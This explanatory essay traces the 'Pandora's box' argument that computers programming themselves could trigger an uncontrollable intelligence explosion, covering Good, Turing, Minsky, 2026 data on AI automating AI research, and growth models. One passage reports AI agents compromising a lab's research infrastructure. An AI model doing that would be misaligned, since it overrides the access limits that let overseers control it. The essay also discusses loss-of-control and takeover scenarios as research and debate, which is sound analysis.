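# The "Pandora's box" argument about AI: could computers writing their own programs be a catastrophic turning point?

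## Where the argument comes from and what it claims

The "Pandora's box" argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is a warning about computers that write their own programs. The claim is that once machines match people at programming, they could build better machines, which could build better ones still, until people permanently lost control of the outcome. The name comes from the philosopher Huw Price, who told the University of Cambridge in 2012, for a feature about a new research centre, that people need to take seriously the possibility of "a 'Pandora's box' moment with AGI that, if missed, could be disastrous". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do all the kinds of intellectual work that people do, whereas the chess programs and face recognisers of that time each did one job.

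The new centre was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Price founded with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to create Skype, and Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society. They used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic dangers to the human species from its own technology, and their proposal covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. Price (2013) describes the centre's origins in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who rated his own chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard such ideas before, but never from someone with a career in software who found them so pressing. He already knew Rees, who had been warning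 about biotechnology, and brought the two together.

Price told the university that nobody could predict such a moment with certainty, and that this uncertainty was the reason to study it. He also thought it was dangerous that the subject sounded like science fiction, because that could keep serious researchers away from risks that might be real.

### What Price said and what the feature added

The mention of programming comes from the feature's writer, not from Price's quoted words about the box. The writer suggests that the decisive moment could arrive if machines become as good as people at programming and at developing "their own technologies". The writer equates this moment with the "intelligence explosion" of the mathematician I. J. Good, and adds that it might leave people behind permanently.

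It is still fair to connect the claim with Price, because he and Tallinn drew the same link under their own names in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?* (2012). They start from the steady advance of AI in narrow fields such as chess, trivia games and speech recognition. Most of that advance had done little harm, but their greatest concern is that computers might take over the fields that govern the speed and direction of technological progress, such as programming. When computers become better programmers than people, they write, progress moves from the speed of human thought and communication to the speed of silicon.

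Price and Tallinn expect harm because they see no reason to assume that intelligent machines would want what people want. Almost everything people care about, including survival, matters to them because of an evolutionary history that no computer program shares. Hostility is an animal emotion too, so there is no reason to assume that machines would be hostile, and the more likely danger is indifference. Price and Tallinn point out that gorillas are dying out mostly because people control the environment in ways that suit people, not because people bear them ill will.

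Nearly all of this gloomy reasoning appears in the article as the view of "the pessimists". What Price and Tallinn assert in their own voice is weaker. They think that nobody knew enough in 2012 to estimate the risk with confidence, and that a suspicious attitude would be sensible even if there were good reason to think the risk very small. People use expensive robots to investigate suspicious packages, after all, knowing that only a tiny proportion will turn out to be bombs. (Price later put forward a general rule for risks of this kind.)

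The 2013 essay shows where Price himself stood. He had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, though he did expect a "major tipping point" when intelligence "escapes its biological constraints", and he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through it in reasonable shape. He rested this on three propositions:

- The level and general shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day.
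- This accidental endowment is nonetheless essential to people. It makes them who they are, and it explains their success as a species.
- Technology is likely to give people a way round the biological limits, either by altering their own minds or by building machines of comparable ability.

Most objections target the last of these, and Price spends much of the essay answering them. To those who think computers will always lack something that human minds have, he replies that the practical question is which of the two controls the environment better. A machine with a simple goal, such as making furniture, might take over resources that people need even if it could not appreciate the sublime. To those who doubt that machines can get that far, he points to the brain as proof that a physical system can, and asks at which stage of evolution, from fish to early mammals to humans, brains would become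 impossible to imitate. He concedes that biology may have reached some fundamental maximum, or that people may be unable to work out how the brain does it for the foreseeable future, but he would not bet his grandchildren's future on either.

None of the three propositions depends on computers writing programs. Price mentions self-improving machines early in the essay, attributing the idea to Good, but his argument doesn't rely on them. His tipping point could therefore arrive without runaway self-improvement, for instance if human engineers slowly built each better machine themselves. The claim that programming is the critical skill needs separate support, which means going back to the people who first made it.

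### Turing, Good and Minsky

Price and Tallinn credit the idea to Good and date it to 1965, but its parts are older. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the computing pioneer Alan Turing was already picturing in 1950 how machine intelligence might take off once it reached a "critical mass", a term from nuclear physics for the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people. In a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then humans, as a species, should "feel greatly humbled".

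He was blunter in a second broadcast that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given for a discussion programme from Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The danger does not depend on programming in either passage.

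That part came from Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war. In a few lines of *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably cross the threshold from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". The Cambridge feature repeated this criterion sixty years later.

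Good (1959) added the feedback loop in a lecture to IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design an even better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good also worried that there would be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size. He therefore valued early experiments in simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give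 people a chance to adapt.

The version that later writers quote is from 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the basic argument on the subject in *The Singularity*, an analysis that Price and Tallinn recommend to their readers. (The Cambridge feature places Good's paper in *New Scientist*. His own publication list, Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003), puts it in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*; the *New Scientist* piece of April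 1965 was a different one, "Logic of man and machine".)

Good's definition doesn't support his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. By definition, the machine could design a better machine, but an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one as easy or easier, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Good also used two different tests. In 1965 the machine had to beat people at everything, including designing machines, while in 1951 it only had to program itself. A computer might pass the 1951 test while remaining poor at much else, and the 1965 definition doesn't cover that case. Price and Tallinn take the narrower view, worrying about computers as intelligent as people "at least" in the domains that matter to technological progress.

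Good did not mean the 1965 paper as a warning either. He opens it by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and only later adds that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He admitted that the human race might become redundant and that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, but he thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He later changed his mind. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" in that opening sentence should now read "extinction". He had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

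His dates were wrong as well. Good (1962) guessed 1978, though he warned that he might be mistaken, and in the 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. These errors are a reason to distrust confident timetables, including those of pessimists, but they have little bearing on what such a machine would do.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, added a condition that Good had left out. In a 1966 passage, which Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints, he wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Programs at the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to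 begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", and he left open whether people could keep some sort of control.

The writer Vernor Vinge later gave this runaway process its most famous name, the technological singularity. Price and Tallinn's article opens with him. Asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, Vinge replied, "Yes, but only briefly". His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's definition at length. Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intellect was what mattered, because faster progress alone would bring only a glut of technical riches.

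### The image of the box

In the Greek myth, Zeus sends Pandora, the first woman, to punish mankind after Prometheus steals fire from the gods. She opens a large jar (the "box" is a later mistranslation), and sickness, toil and other evils escape into the world. By the time she closes it, only hope is left inside.

People who call AI a Pandora's box are claiming that the harm starts at one moment, that whoever opens the box doesn't know what is inside, and that nothing that gets out will go back in. Price's sentence fits this, except that Pandora's mistake was to open the box, while Price fears that people will miss the moment. That fear implies that people could do something useful if they recognised the moment.

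The image is weakest in its picture of who opens the box. Pandora lifts the lid alone and all at once, whereas many companies, universities and governments are building AI gradually, so people can see what one system does before the next arrives. Price and Tallinn wrote that, unlike a ticking parcel, AI is something that hundreds of developers and scientists are still putting together, and they called this perhaps the best cause for optimism. But involving so many people can also be a danger. In the 2013 essay, Price described the people in charge of humanity's fate as a "very large and poorly organized committee", and if each member of a committee raises the lid a little, the box can end up open without anyone having decided to open it.

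### The argument step by step

The following steps combine points from Good, from Price and Tallinn, and from the Cambridge feature. None of these sources sets out the argument in exactly this form.

1. Machines will come to match people at writing programs, including the programs that make up, train or improve machines like themselves.
2. Past that point, progress in AI feeds on itself, because each better machine helps to build the next.
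3. The result is permanent. People cannot later reverse it.
4. By default, the result is bad for people. "By default" means unless someone takes deliberate steps to make it otherwise, and the steps work.
5. People may miss the moment, because they do not notice it or because they notice and act too late.
6. So the possibility deserves serious attention now.

The last line is the conclusion, and the five before it support it in different ways. If progress is not self-reinforcing, machines that program well could still be dangerous, but there would be no turning point to miss. If the change were permanent but turned out well, the result would be the Utopia of Good's 1959 lecture. If the danger were bound to be obvious as it approached, people could safely wait until they saw it coming.

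The conclusion is also much more modest than the premises. Someone who gave each of the five premises an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the whole sequence at about 3 per cent. They would not expect the catastrophe, but by the reasoning about suspicious packages, they should still want somebody to look into it. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely. Showing that a premise is uncertain is not enough, because Price already acknowledged the uncertainty in 2012.

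Chan, Hinton, Pachocki and others restated the argument for current systems in a September 2026 paper. The machines it concerns have changed since Good wrote his review in 1951, when a program was a list of instructions that a person had worked out step by step. An AI model, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, is a very large set of numbers, which nobody chooses by hand, together with a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer.

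Training sets the model's numbers. A computer gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the model's guess with the right answer. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages the model attempts whole tasks, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Good expected something close to this in 1965, when he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

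An AI agent is a model that other software runs in a loop with access to tools. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program can read the code, change it, run it, look at the error message and try again, without a person approving each step. The program may be a website or a game, but it may also be the code that trains the next model.

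## What it means for computers to write their own programs

Self-programming means computers writing the programs that make up, train or improve computers like themselves. Computers have done some of this since the 1950s. The "self" may be the running program, a copy of it, or a successor that replaces it. Cases can be ranked roughly by how much of the work people hand over to computers.

| Case | What the "self" is | What people still do |
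|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | A copy, translated afresh | Write the compiler and think of every improvement |
| Self-modifying code | The same program, while it runs | Work out each change in advance |
| Programs found by search (genetic programming, AlphaEvolve) | Usually some other program, occasionally part of a successor | Choose the problem and write the test that scores the results |
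| The Gödel machine (a design on paper) | The same program, including the part that makes the changes | Set the goal and the starting assumptions |
| AI that writes most of the code for the next AI | A successor | Set goals, judge results, decide what to train and release |
| AI that also chooses the goals and trains the next AI | A successor | Supervise, at most |

### From compilers to the Gödel machine

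A compiler is a program that translates instructions from a language people can read into the numerical codes a processor carries out. In the early 1950s programmers did much of this translating by hand, so the makers of the first compilers promoted them as "automatic programming". In 1954 John Backus and his colleagues at IBM expected their planned language, FORTRAN, to "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". FORTRAN took over most of the translating, but programmers went on to write larger programs, and "coding" came to mean the work that was left. The software engineer David Parnas remarked in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always been a name for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

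A compiler can also translate itself, as Tim Hart and Mike Levin showed at MIT in 1962 with a compiler for the language Lisp. Suppose a programmer writes an improved compiler in the same language that it translates. The old compiler turns the text into a working program. That program can then translate its own text, and the result may run faster because the improved compiler translated it. Another round produces an identical program, which engineers use as a check that the compiler works. The gains stop there because the compiler only applies the improvements that the programmer wrote.

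Self-modifying code is the most literal case of a program rewriting itself. On some early computers, a program that added up a list of numbers had to rewrite the address inside its own "add" instruction on every pass to fetch the next number. The program changed itself as it ran, but a person had worked out every change beforehand. Programmers mostly gave up the technique once hardware offered a simpler way to step through a list.

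A computer that searches for programs, by contrast, can find one that nobody had thought of. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM had a machine make random changes to short programs and favour the instructions that seemed to help. The machine learned a few trivial tasks, but more slowly than it would have by pure chance. Genetic programming, which John Koza developed at Stanford around 1990, did better by imitating breeding. The computer scores a population of programs on a task, swaps pieces between the best ones, and repeats this over many generations.

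AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, replaces the blind swapping with language models from the Gemini family, which read promising programs and propose edits. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the design of chip circuits. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had also sped up one calculation in the training of Gemini itself by 23 per cent, which shortened the training as a whole by 1 per cent. AI did help to improve AI in this case, but one round of improvement gained very little. People must also write the test that scores each program, so AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can measure success.

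Minsky's condition of 1966 was that a self-improving program must recognise an improvement when it finds one. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design that meets this condition by requiring proof. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary work, a quantity to maximise as its goal, and axioms describing its hardware, code and surroundings. While it works, it also searches for proofs. If it proves that making a change now would serve the goal better than continuing to search, it makes the change. It can change any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

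In theory, a Gödel machine would rewrite its own code without a person checking the changes, which is more control than any AI company had handed over by late 2026. Nobody has built a complete one, mainly because the machine must prove that a change is useful before making it. Engineers usually find out whether a new training method works by trying it, because they have no axioms from which to prove the answer. Gödel's theorem, after which the machine is named, also implies that some useful changes can't be proved useful even in principle.

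In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof requirement in their "Darwin Gödel Machine", a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of the versions that work. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent rewrote the comparatively short software around a language model but did not change the model itself, which provided most of the ability.

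### Building a successor

Somebody has to train a model further or train a new one to change its abilities, so "self-improvement" at AI companies nearly always means building a successor. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that each new version of Claude, the company's AI model, could eventually come from the version before it, without human involvement. When Claude edits training code today, the edit takes effect in a later model, once a training run has finished, and the Claude that made it stays the same. The company can keep the old model and compare it with the new one.

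News reports often blur the distinction between a company's code and its AI model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* bases its headline on a figure for Anthropic's codebase, which includes the software behind products such as the claude.ai website. Training produces the numbers that make up Claude, and only part of the 80 per cent is code used in that process.

A model can help shape its successor without writing any code. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that recursive improvement can take many forms, and that AI is plausibly already creating better training data for later models. For example, a model can write good worked solutions for its successor to learn from.

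### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its working software, in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

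Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Suppose, in arithmetic like that which came up when Thomas Kwa analysed the figure, that engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning and meetings, and that each piece of code still needs as much of that other work. Even if coding then took no time, output could only double. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work has become faster too, or that engineers now produce a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey supports the second explanation, since 27 per cent of the work staff did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. A post on Redwood Research's blog that autumn guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive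 even with AI writing 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

The researchers' own estimates of the gain were higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because other research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

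Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether those sessions succeeded.

Claude's clearest lead over people is on experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold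 figure doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. It is better evidence of how quickly Claude has improved at this kind of task. As with AlphaEvolve, people set the measure of success and the machine searches for code that does well on it.

Writing code and running set experiments are only parts of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index to estimate how much of all this research AI now carries out. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated the degree of automation on a six-level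 scale from the research group Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, as of August 2026, AI led about 26 per cent of the work, meaning it did most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the share done with only high-level supervision at 1 per cent in March, so nearly all of the rise took place within five months.

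The 26 per cent is Claude's estimate of its own contribution, and it covers one company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published different measurements that point the same way. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

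These agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agent-hours also measure effort, and a researcher can leave several agents running on work that produces nothing useful. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, though it may take them hours or days. They also quote Google as saying it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas.

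Outsiders can check very little of this. The non-profit evaluator METR looked at internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every doubt.

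### Choosing what to try

The companies say that the work left to people is mostly judgement. Researchers at OpenAI still set priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August 2026, although use of the agents had grown in every category of research work. Anthropic says that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

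Anthropic tested this using real research sessions from early 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025.

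The 64 per cent figure alone is weak evidence that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, and an ordinary suggestion will often beat a known mistake. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. That set is skewed in the opposite direction, so the win rate on a typical day lies somewhere in between. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

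Judging a whole project before it starts seems to be harder for AI. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score again. The team kept only the comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. That left 92 pairs of proposals. The team estimated that another human researcher would agree about which proposal was better 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most models were close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. These included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

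With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Small differences between models could also be due to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a real chance to think. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little computation and could not search the web. The labels are also opinions about which proposal is better, since nobody carried out the projects to check.

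AI has sometimes done better when there is an outcome to check against. Chan and colleagues cite work in which language models predicted more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

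Feedback may explain the difference between these results and TASTE. An agent with a reliable score can try many things and keep whatever works, which takes less foresight than picking a good project in advance. Building a successor involves some questions that come with a score, such as how fast the training code runs, and others that don't, such as whether a new safety method will still work on much more capable models.

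### What becomes of the 2012 warning

The Cambridge feature placed the decisive moment at the point when computers match people at both programming and developing their own technologies. AI systems have largely matched people at programming, though they still fail at some tasks. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, and many engineers there consider it as good as their own. On some well-defined tasks, they are far better than any person.

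Progress has sped up over the same period. According to Anthropic, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. But there has been no visible turning point after which people could not change course. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it was still able to shut down the service it used for training, restore it with tighter restrictions, and pause part of the training of its newest models for two weeks.

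On one reading, this means that the argument has failed. Good in 1951 and the feature in 2012 both attached a momentous consequence to a recognisable skill, and AI has since acquired the skill without that consequence following. This is probably because programming was never the only constraint on AI research. Researchers also need computing power for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Anyone who now says that the real danger lies at the next level of ability can expect the objection that they will say the same again when AI reaches that level.

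The evidence for this reading is still rather thin because very little time has passed. Anthropic's staff estimate that Claude's code became as good as theirs around the middle of 2026. A large training run can take three months or more, which left time for only one or two generations of successors by December. If the consequences were to build up gradually over many generations, the first few might look much like what has happened so far.

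On the other reading, programming always stood for a machine's power to give itself new abilities. In 1951 a computer's abilities came from its program, so a machine that could write its own programs would have that power. A modern AI model's abilities come mostly from training, so a machine would now need to do the whole job of producing a better model, including choosing the experiments, preparing the data, running the training and judging the results. The 2012 texts allow this reading, since both the feature and Price and Tallinn's article treated programming as only part of what mattered.

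This second reading is stronger, and it justifies moving the critical point up the ladder. But it abandons the simple claim that programming skill is enough to trigger the explosion, and the evidence of 2026 counts heavily against that claim. People can still disagree about how far up the critical point should go. Anthropic argues that AI need not learn to choose its own goals. Most progress in the field has come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so progress could go on compounding even if people still set the direction and AI did nearly everything else. Someone who thinks research is driven mainly by choosing the right problem would put the critical point at the very top, where AI also sets the goals.

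Both versions are harder to watch for than the original. People can see whether a computer can program, but the share of research that AI leads is an estimate that companies make about themselves, partly by asking their own models. There may also be no single moment to watch for, since Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of large changes may be a better picture of the future than one step. For the next stage, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. At a further stage, AI would carry out the whole process by itself, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

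## What would make it a threshold and not a gradual change

A "turning point" in AI could be a level of ability, a change in how progress happens, or a point of no return. The Cambridge feature treated these as one event, but each could happen without the others, and one could be sudden while another was gradual.

### Ability, acceleration and the point of no return

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI research being "automatable" and a "self-sustaining acceleration". AI research is automatable once AI can by itself make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A self-sustaining acceleration means that progress in AI keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers, chips or other inputs from outside.

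In these economists' models, the ability does not necessarily bring the acceleration, although Good assumed it would. AI might take over all of a company's research and make it several times faster, but progress could then slow down again as improvements became harder to find. The acceleration could also come before the ability. AI that is worse than people at choosing experiments might speed up the rest of their work so much that each improvement led to a larger one, while people were still taking part.

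Whether a process has passed a point of no return depends on what people can still do about it. Operators of a nuclear reactor let the chain reaction grow whenever they raise the power, then use control rods to level it off. Similarly, a self-amplifying loop in AI research would not be a loss of control as long as someone could stop it.

People could also lose control without any such loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers AI that makes research ten times faster and then keeps it at that speed. Each year would then produce a decade's worth of progress, and Ord thinks this would bring many of the same dangers even though the shape of the growth curve hadn't changed.

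### The standard growth model

Several recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it relates the amount of research labour (L) to the efficiency of AI software (A), meaning how much work the software does with a given amount of computing power.

increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

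The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally no more than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about half. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed human workforce and a β of 0.4, the percentage growth rate of A would fall by about a quarter each time A doubled.

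Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L, and dividing both sides by A to get the proportional growth rate, gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Since δ and C stay the same, the growth rate now depends only on A. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so the switch lies at r = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which A has before the division. That number also passes 1 when λ equals β, but the two usually differ: with λ at 0.6 and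 β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.)

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) derives a rule from equations of this kind. In its simplest form, the rule is that each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

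| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 times | 35 months | 9 months |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | The same | 60 months | 60 months |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.07 times | 84 months | 167 months |

The difference takes time to show. Three doublings take about 16 months when r is 1.5 and 19 months when it is 0.75. The difference is even harder to see when r is close to 1. If β is 0.4, ten doublings take 56 months when λ is 0.42 (r = 1.05) and 64 months when λ is 0.38 (r = 0.95). Growth is speeding up in the first case and slowing down in the second, but people would notice little difference between them for about five years.

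Researchers usually use past data to estimate which side of the threshold AI is on. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, under the conventional model, automated research would accelerate if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them have grown. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the feedback loop is below the threshold as of September 2026, though getting stronger.

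### What the simple equation leaves out

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour, so Davidson and Houlden attribute only part of progress to labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the exponent on labour halves. A λ of 0.6 would act like a λ of 0.3, which alone would turn the accelerating case in the table into the slowing one.

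Holding computing power fixed also leaves out ways AI could increase it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes a software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it helps produce more chips. Better AI can also earn money that pays for more research. According to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software loop that would slow down on its own could therefore be part of a larger system that accelerates, though perhaps years later, because building factories takes longer than improving programs.

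The value of r may also change. Software can't improve forever on the same chips, so Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. If r starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is thirty doublings away, r falls by 0.05 each time and reaches 1 after ten doublings. Those ten doublings take about 38 months, compared with 35 if r stayed at 1.5. No later doubling takes less than about two and a half months, and progress slows once r falls below 1.

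Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar when AI is good at only some parts of the job. For example, training a model might require two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI might be able to improve just one. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total needed for training would only halve. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which the loop amplifies itself for a time, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

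They also warn that a self-amplifying loop could be narrow. It needs AI to get better at improving AI, which often means optimising something a computer can measure. AI might not improve as fast in medicine, law or management, where good data may be scarce and results are harder to check. In that case, the dynamics of research inside AI companies would change much more than the wider economy.

### A reproduction number for AI research

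In epidemiology, the reproduction number is how many people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI research, called the recursive reproduction number. It is the gain that an improvement feeds back into AI research, divided by how fast further progress gets harder.

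AI might propose a hundred useful changes to a training method, but they have no effect on the next model unless they pass their tests and a person or an AI system adopts them. Burtsev therefore multiplies the potential gain from an improvement by the fraction that remains after testing and adoption. An AI system that works alone but produces mostly faulty results may have a low reproduction number, while a team of people and AI that checks and adopts good ideas quickly may have a high one.

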